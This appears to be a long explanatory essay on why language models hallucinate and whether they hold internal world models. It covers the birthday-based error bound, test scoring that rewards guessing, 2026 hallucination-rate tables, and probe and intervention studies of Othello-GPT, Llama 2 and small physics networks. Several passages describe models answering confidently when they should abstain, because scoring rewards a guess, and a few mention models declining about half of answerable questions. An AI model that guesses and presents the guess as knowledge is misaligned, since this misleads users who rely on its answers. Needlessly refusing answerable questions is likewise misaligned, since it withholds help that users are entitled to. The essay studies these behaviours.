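For questions, the formula counts the right and wrong answers to each question separately. A birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model was not trained on a group of people's birthdays but always names a date. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge is then right about all the false dates and wrong about all the true ones, which makes err_iiv one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The true rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.7 percent. If the model has learned 80 of every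 100 birthdays and picks a date at random for the rest, err_iiv falls to 0.1, the formula gives at least 19.7 percent, and the true rate is 19.9 percent.

### Birthdays that appear only once

Predicting how often a real network will go wrong requires an estimate of how many of the facts people ask about were missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues adapt a method of Alan Turing's that uses the facts that appear exactly once. If a randomly chosen statement about a birthday is removed from the training text and used as a question, the remaining text lacks the answer when it mentions that person's birthday nowhere else. The share of birthday statements that appear only once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often a new question will be about a person whose birthday the network has never read.

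Say the training text contains N = 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.2. The theorem then guarantees, with a probability of at least 99 percent, that

err ≥ 0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

which comes to 0.18 − δ. Kalai's team also proves that some calibrated method would err no more than about 20.1 percent of the time, so the estimate is nearly exact. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many texts.

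This bound contains no term for the number of parameters. A larger network can't work out a date that no text gave it, and more text helps only if it supplies missing facts or repeats rare ones. Since new text also mentions new people, the singleton rate may not fall. But such errors hardly show a defect in the network's world model, because a person with a perfect memory who had read the same text and had to name a date would do no better.

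The theorem also assumes that the answer to each question is independent of the answers to all the others. Birthdays fit this assumption, but falling objects don't, because they all obey the same laws and watching some fall helps predict how the next one will. The singleton rate therefore sets no minimum for physical or causal mistakes. The general formula still applies to these mistakes, but err_iiv then depends on whether the network has learned the laws, which believers in scaling and their critics dispute.

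Some mistakes about rules come from the kind of model. Many language models in the 1980s were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Such a model treats "She lost it and was completely out of" the same as "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of". Kalai and colleagues show that when both sentences are equally common, the model must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. No amount of text would correct this, but a model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limitation.

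Counting letters caused a similar problem. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Such models receive the word as a few tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter in its reasoning and found one D. If the two models had similar training data, R1 gained a better way of using what it had learned.

### Why models guess

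A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text badly, because people who mention a birthday usually give the date. The lower bound applies to a model that has to match its training text, including how often that text gives an answer. After pretraining, a developer can teach the model to abstain. Kalai's team describes a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because the system isn't calibrated to the text and so its δ is large.

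Developers have only partly used this freedom, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than it would get for saying "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

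"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state a confidence level t, and that scoring should give one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80 percent confidence in its answer should then abstain, because answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. A model with 95 percent confidence should answer, because it would score half a point on average.

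The arithmetic shows that a developer who wants high scores has a reason to train models to guess. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from these incentives, since Kalai's team did not train models under both kinds of scoring and compare them. Searching the web helps with missing facts, but ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

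In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the broader claim that any language model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the correct answers, and no model can learn all such functions.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves a similar result by listing all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the construction returns to each model infinitely many times, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically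 negligible* (2025) also proves that a single set of correct answers can make every model wrong infinitely often, whatever its architecture or training data.

These proofs are valid, but they have little bearing on whether networks misrepresent the world. The "correct" answers are defined to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that facts about bridges or falling glasses are arranged that way. Abstaining doesn't help a model, because "I don't know" counts as a failure unless it is the defined answer. The argument also applies to every computer program, so it is no reason to prefer the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favours.

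Hallucinations can be inevitable and still statistically negligible, because infinitely many errors can be extremely rare. A model that was wrong about every question over a million words long, and right about all the others, would satisfy the theorem, but no user would ever notice.

*Innovation* (2026) therefore separates whether a model hallucinates at all from how often it does. The first question is easy to answer for most language models. A model that gives every possible string some probability will sometimes produce a false one, as Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out. Kalai and Vempala tried to answer the second question with their earlier version of the birthday theorem.

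In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, however, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show that for broad classes of languages, a model that learns from examples and goes beyond them must either generate some invalid strings or be unable to generate some valid ones. Applied to facts, this suggests that a model cautious enough never to be wrong will fail to answer some questions that it could have answered correctly.

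### Signs that a model can tell when it is guessing

A model's probabilities often contain information that its answers leave out. A user who sees only the answer B can't tell whether the model gave it a probability of 30 percent or 99 percent. OpenAI measured how well GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the result. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70 percent probability were right about 70 percent of the time. Afterwards it was less well calibrated.

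Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A model that gave each of four options a probability of 25 percent would be perfectly calibrated and useless. But if a model gives low probabilities to its wrong answers and high ones to its right answers, it has some information about which of its answers to trust. In a 2022 study that Kalai's team cites, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. Larger models were well calibrated when the questions came in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new kinds.

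In 2025 other researchers at Anthropic traced part of a mechanism for this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. One group of features leads the model to decline to answer questions and is active by default. A second group responds to familiar people and things and suppresses the first. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the second group became active and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer. They then activated the second group artificially, and the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

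The same mechanism can fail without interference. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one that other people had written. Recognising his name was enough to suppress the refusal, but the model apparently couldn't recall a paper of his. This mistake can arise because the model treats recognising somebody as a sign that it can answer a question about them, so it need not have stored a false belief that Karpathy wrote that paper.

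This is direct evidence about a cause, because changing the internal activity changed the answer. But it comes from a few prompts and one fairly small model, and other hallucinations may have other causes, such as the recall failures that Calderon's team found.

### Knowing and guessing in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures knowledge and guessing separately. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, which models must answer without searching the web. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than answering partially or declining to answer. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than abstaining does.

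A model's error rate depends heavily on which questions are in the denominator. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the edition from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, so it got about 12 percent of all questions wrong. Those wrong answers are 13 percent of the questions it answered either rightly or wrongly, and 57 percent of those it didn't get right. The test defines the hallucination rate as the last of these figures.

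The same subtraction works for the models with the highest accuracy on two earlier editions of the ranking. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57 percent and a net score of 20, and a later edition listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67 percent and 43. The table gives approximate percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
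| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so the last row comes from a harder set and the improvement is probably larger than it looks. Across these models, correct answers rose and wrong answers fell. Yet when Fable 5.2 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining to answer. The scoring partly encourages this, because with a penalty of one point, a model gains on average by answering whenever its answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

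Other current models guess much less. Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4 percent, so it answered at most about 4 percent of all questions wrongly, a third as many as Fable 5.2. It also answered fewer correctly, at most about two thirds, since the three highest net scores, all 64 or more, belonged to Fable 5.2 at different settings.

Very small models can have low hallucination rates too. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8 percent, and on the earlier edition Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5-1B a rate of 1 percent. A model can get a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines nearly all the others. Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai.

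*KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two older models of similar size and knowledge. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) each matched the reference description for 38.8 percent of the people and things in the test. Llama hallucinated on another 30 percent and declined to answer on the remaining 31 percent, while Gemma hallucinated on 59 percent and declined on fewer than 3 percent. Models can also be too cautious. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

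Larger models tend to know more, but whether they guess less depends mainly on how developers train them. A company's newer model can guess more than the one before it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same.

Figures from different testers are hard to compare. Anthropic measured a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the test's public questions, while Artificial Analysis gave 43 to Fable 5.1, which is the same network with more safeguards. Developers may also revise their own figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent a few hours later. In the same revision, OpenAI lowered the rate for the older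 GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, although neither model had changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate.

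## What has been found inside networks trained to predict

Test scores and hallucination rates describe what a model writes. To find out whether it has a world model, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes to produce its answer. A network computes in steps called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token the network has read. The numbers have no labels, so researchers need ways to find out what they represent.

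### Reading and changing internal activity

A probe is a small model that learns to read a fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose a language model reads that a glass stands on a table 90 centimetres high. To find out whether its activity still contains the height, researchers could give it thousands of similar sentences, record the numbers at one layer, train a probe to estimate the height from them, and test the probe on new sentences. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

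A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. The height was in the sentence, so some trace of it would survive almost any processing, and a powerful probe could do much of the computation needed to recover it. For comparison, researchers also probe an untrained network, whose parameters are random. If the probe does about as well there, training has added nothing that it can detect. Even a large difference doesn't show that the network uses the information, because it might carry the height from layer to layer and still output "shattered" after every fall.

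An intervention tests whether the network uses the quantity that a probe reads. Researchers change the activity partway through the calculation so that the probe reads one centimetre instead of 90, then let the network finish and look at the output. If the network now writes that the glass was fine, the quantity affects its output. If the output stays the same, the network either doesn't use that quantity or has another copy of it elsewhere.

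### A board that the network never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

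The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to C5 or that there was a board at all. Li's team trained one copy on about 112,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the move that the second copy rated most probable was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, or about once in 170 games. The rate was 5.17 percent for the tournament copy and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

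The second copy had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time in games it could not have seen.

They then trained probes to read whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at any layer:

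| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

On a 64-square board, an error of 1.7 percent is about one wrong square, and an error of 25 percent is 16. The nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its success on the trained networks can't be due only to the probe being more powerful.

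Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game and altered its activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because the later layers partly restored the true colour from the list of moves. If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted as errors any that were illegal on that board and any legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity unchanged.

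Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These cases are especially convincing because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have no basis for predicting moves on such boards. Othello-GPT still predicted the moves that the rules allow there, so it must have been working them out from the discs it represented.

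The same method shows which squares a prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had to predict good players' moves.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes' error never fell below 20 percent, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code, in which Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, making about one mistake every four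 boards. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this code suits the task, since the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own.

The earlier linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two facts: whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m × t, where +1 means black. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of m and t separates the two colours across all four combinations, whereas a nonlinear probe can compute the product. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

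The simpler encoding also makes intervention easier. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs on the represented board into the player's own just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer. This averaged 0.10 errors, slightly better than the older method. Removing a disc averaged 0.02 errors. They also found that the network represents which discs the latest move has flipped.

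A very small network can have such a representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe could read the board from a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT has to compute the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It can't update the board after every move, as people do, because a network of its kind doesn't feed the results of its later layers back into its earlier ones. Nanda and colleagues note that working through a game move by move would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and Othello-GPT has eight.

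In 2024 other researchers examined the network's internals to find out how it does so. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if somebody has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule works only for those squares, not for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The researchers also counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and found single neurons that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because a corner, for example, is hardly ever a legal move early on.

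Their best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with a large collection of such rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that the network did not learn unified rules for every situation, as a person would.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so the network can often predict legal moves without working out the full position. But changing the represented board in these late positions still changed the predictions to match, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

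*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) provides the best answer to the stronger sceptical claim that the board exists only in the probe, which learned it from labelled examples. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy using a method that learns without labelled examples. The seven models had also learned very similar features of the board.

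This is good evidence that the networks represent the board, but it doesn't show how they compute it. Many local rules can together produce one correct board, which the network then uses to choose moves, so both findings can be true. They have different implications for how compressed the model is. A thousand local rules are much longer than the rules of Othello, which fit in a paragraph, but far shorter than a list of all possible games. A network that relies on local rules can also make mistakes in rare positions that no rule covers well.

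### Places and dates in Llama 2

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in ordinary language models. They collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also collected the names of historical figures, the titles of works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines, each with a date. They ran each item through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to read its latitude and longitude, or its date, from the models' internal activations.

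The table shows how well the probes did on names held back from training. The measure, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Names | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
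| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models did better on all six sets. The gain was modest for the world map, which was already good in the smallest model, and larger for headlines and the streets of New York. The amount of training text seems to matter too. Llama 2 did much better than Pythia, an older family of models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama 2 was trained on about seven times as much text.

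They also raise a serious objection to their own result. Suppose a model represents only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from its training examples where each country lies, and put every place in the middle of its country. The resulting map would look impressive, but the locations would come from the probe's training examples rather than from the model.

To test this, they trained probes on every country but one and checked where the probe put places in the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give 50 percent. In the largest model, the share rose from 7.1 percent with ordinary testing to 16.4 percent for missing countries. The probe usually placed a missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. So the models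 represent more than which country a place is in, though some of the geography comes from the probe. In a similar test on dates, leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5 to 11.9 percent.

The benefit of size mostly disappears in this stricter test. For missing countries, the error was 17.0 percent in the smallest Llama model, 15.6 in the middle one and 16.4 in the largest. For missing boroughs of New York, it fell from 47.3 to 43.3 percent, which is still close to chance. Larger models seem to place more names accurately without having a clearly better overall geometry, at least over this range of sizes.

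None of this shows that a model uses its map. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that respond to places or dates, and they tested one of the date neurons in the smallest Llama model. They gave the model the title of a famous song, film or book, followed by words such as "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. In all three cases, this could change which decade the model predicted. This is evidence that the model uses its representation of dates, but it comes from one neuron and a few titles. A test as strong as the one on Othello-GPT would change the network's representation of a city's location to place it further north, then check whether the model's answers about the city's climate and neighbours changed. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they "conjecture, but do not show" that such representations support a broader causal model.

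In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell classifies these findings as maps on Jacob Andreas's scale of world models. She thinks a language model that tracks who is doing what in a story may have something like an orrery, which also represents change. As of 2025, she knew of little evidence for detailed simulators of cause and effect in language models.

### Above, below and behind

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) is about how a language model represents the arrangement of objects in a scene, instead of places on a globe. The researchers gave a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and looked for a direction in its activity that corresponds to each of six spatial relations. The directions for "above" and "below" were roughly opposite. Adding the directions for "above"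 and "right" gave nearly the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". The average difference across the four diagonals of this kind was 6 degrees.

This precision depends on how Tehenan and colleagues measured it. They got 6 degrees after reducing the activity to the few dimensions in which the relations differ most. In the full activity the average difference was 67 degrees, which is much less precise but still closer than chance, since two random directions among thousands of dimensions would be almost 90 degrees apart.

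They also added one of the directions to the model's activity and asked it where the object was. The model gave the new position in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because the phrase is spread over several tokens, but that doesn't explain the result for "behind", which is one word.

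This test is also easier to pass than the one on Othello-GPT. Adding the direction for "above" may make the *word* "above" more likely without changing the model's internal representation of the scene. In Othello-GPT, changing a disc on the internal board changed which moves were legal, and the network had to work out the new legal moves. A comparable test here would tell the model that the cup is above the table and the book is above the cup, edit its internal representation to put the cup below the table, and ask about the book. The study also covered only fixed positions, so it doesn't show whether the model represents how objects move.

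### A weight on a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied change directly. They trained 25 very small networks of the kind used in language models (transformers) to predict the motion of a weight that bounces on a spring without friction. Each network received the position x and speed v at a series of moments and had to predict both at the next one. If the weight oscillates with frequency ω and the time between moments is Δt, the exact answer is

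x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

Suppose ω is 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1. A quarter of a cycle later, it passes through the middle at x = 0 with velocity −1. A cruder method multiplies the starting velocity, which is zero, by the elapsed time, so it predicts that the weight is still at x = 1. Such approximations are good when Δt is small, but some time steps in the training data were as long as a whole cycle.

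Kantamneni and colleagues compared three known numerical methods that the networks might be using. Each method relies on its own intermediate quantities. The exact method, the matrix exponential, uses the four numbers that multiply x and v in the equations above. The researchers asked whether a probe could read each method's quantities, whether networks that represented them better also predicted better, how much of the networks' internal activity they accounted for, and whether changing them changed the predictions as expected.

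The exact method did best on every measure. Its quantities accounted for up to 78 percent of the variation in internal activity, compared with 42 and 53 percent for the other two methods. The researchers then replaced part of a network's activity with values calculated only from each method's quantities. With the exact method, 18 of the 25 altered networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the others. Changing the quantities to match a different time step also changed the predictions in the right way.

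So these networks appear to have learned the known solution and to apply it one step at a time, without being given the equations. This is closer to a simulator than a map is. But when the researchers added friction, the exact method's quantities accounted for at most 16 percent of the activity, so it is unclear how the networks made those predictions. Kantamneni and colleagues also trained tiny networks on an easier task, multiplying a number by a constant, and found that the larger ones represented the relevant quantity more clearly. Yet a full intervention succeeded in only 4 of the 25 networks trained on that task, so a quantity that could be read clearly often failed the test for use.

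### One skull from two networks

Even if a network's output is entirely correct, its internal structure may be disorganised. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating each point's colour from its position. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program made slightly altered offspring. Visitors didn't need a goal, and one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

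Kumar's team then took a network with the same arrangement of neurons, gave it random parameters and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Each neuron has a value at every point of the picture, so the researchers could also draw each neuron's values as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, with no symmetry until the final layer.

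The difference matters when somebody changes the network. Changing a single parameter of the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink while the rest stays recognisable, but such changes distort the whole picture in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape shared by both halves of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. The researchers hypothesise that large language models have the same defect, and that it makes them worse at generalising, creating and learning new things.

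The demonstration used small image networks that each draw a single picture, so they are very different from language models. The comparison also favours the bred network. Its ancestors survived because visitors liked how their offspring varied, whereas the trained network was only taught to copy one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded useful variation. Kumar and colleagues partly accept this. They cite a 2011 study in which programs, without human choices, bred networks towards a fixed Picbreeder image, and these networks were also more bloated than the originals. A fixed target may therefore do more harm than the usual training method.

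The skulls prove that output alone can't show what is inside a network. The picture shows the network's response to every possible input, so no test of its answers could distinguish the two networks.

### Whether scale would repair the fractures

Kumar and colleagues found hints of the same defect in language models. They told GPT-3 that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 all three times. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. A network with one procedure for adding should give the same answer to both questions. GPT-4 got such questions right whatever the objects.

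GPT-4 may have merged many separate procedures into one, or it may just have more of them, enough to answer questions about both pencils and poultry. Its correct answers are consistent with either explanation. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and many more, to see whether the networks eventually use a single representation of symmetry for all the skulls, but they had not done the experiment. They also argue that even if plentiful data does merge separate procedures, data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where people most want AI to contribute.

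One comparison between language models is evidence that scale helps. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models (2025)* examined questions that need an intermediate step, such as finding the calling code for a landmark by first identifying its country. In Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, researchers could copy the activity for the intermediate step from one type of question into another, and this affected the answer. The model was therefore reusing a representation for different purposes, which is the opposite of fracture. The version with 2 billion parameters had only a weak, noisy form of this mechanism and answered far fewer of the questions correctly. The comparison covers only questions of this kind and two sizes of model.

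The evidence is less complete for the models that companies sell. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, and researchers could check its representation of every square on the board against the true state of the game. Nobody has a list of everything a commercial model ought to represent. Anthropic's researchers have altered single features in such models, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, but a model can start writing about a bridge without working out any consequences of the change.

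*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features (2026)* tests a basic assumption of this research, that a model's activity is a sum of simple features, such as whether a text mentions cats. It derives predictions from this assumption and checks them on two large models that convert texts into lists of numbers, including Google's gemini-embedding-2. It concludes that larger feature-finding tools should recover more and more stable features, both broad and specific. That would give researchers a better inventory of what a model represents, but not a world model, which would also include how a change in one thing affects another.

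Changing the training method may help more than adding parameters. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first. They penalised the first network when the reconstruction failed, which encourages regular patterns that are easy to compress. When they trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, the penalty made the internal patterns more symmetrical, though not in every run.

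Sheppard and colleagues got a more measurable result with a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97, which is related to the clock arithmetic in Neel Nanda's earlier experiment. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible problems and counted the training steps it needed to get at least 99 percent of the other half right. With the usual penalty on large parameters, the median was 98,000 steps. The best version of the new method reduced this to 8,000. They have not shown that the method works on language models. If large models turn out to need such a penalty to become well organised, narrow scaling would not be enough, because the penalty changes what the network is trained to do.

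## Whether learned world models hold in unfamiliar situations

Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves when researchers changed its internal representation of the board to a position that no game can reach. The main reason to want a world model is that it can help a system handle unfamiliar situations like this one. A system that only imitates its training data has little basis for its predictions when a situation is out of distribution, meaning different in kind from that data and not merely absent from it. Researchers can test how a network handles such situations without looking inside it, by forcing it off its route, making unusual moves against it or teaching it a new task. Many networks that predict familiar sequences almost perfectly have failed these tests.

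### A guesser that ignores the board

A program can name legal moves nearly all the time and have no model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Four in a row doesn't end the game, so the only rule is that a full column takes no more discs. If the columns are 1,000 high, each holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, and no column is full in (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3 percent, of states. A program that picks a column at random is certain to make a legal move in those states. With the usual six rows, the share would be 34 percent.

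Vafa's team proves that a network has fully recovered the rules if it identifies the legal next moves without error after every possible sequence of moves. But a network that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering them, because two different states can allow the same moves for a long time. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. Testing only the next move can't show whether a network distinguishes such boards.

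### Compression and distinction

The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. Let W(q) be the set of continuations that the rules allow from state q, and M(s) the set that the network allows after a sequence of moves s. Networks give every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens gets more than 1 percent. The boundary B_W(q₁, q₂) contains the shortest continuations that the rules allow from q₁ but not from q₂, and B_M(s₁, s₂) contains the shortest ones that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂.

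The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so B_M(s₁, s₂) should be empty. The network scores 1 if the set is empty and 0 otherwise.

The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states, and it has two scores:

recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

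Recall measures what share of the real differences between the states the network captures, and precision measures what share of the differences it draws are real. The random Connect-4 program treats all boards alike, so it gets a perfect compression score but zero recall.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa's team applied these tests to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned the pickup and drop-off points of each real ride into a sequence containing the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The networks never received a map. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

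The researchers used three sets of training routes. The first contained the shortest route for each ride, the second contained shortest routes calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. For each set, they trained networks with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters and kept whichever did better on unseen routes.

By the usual standards, all three networks did very well. Between 96 and 99 percent of the routes they gave for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. The table gives percentages:

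| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe reads the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

A probe could usually find the taxi's location in the networks' activity, yet the networks often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. Here too, information that a probe can read doesn't reliably guide the output.

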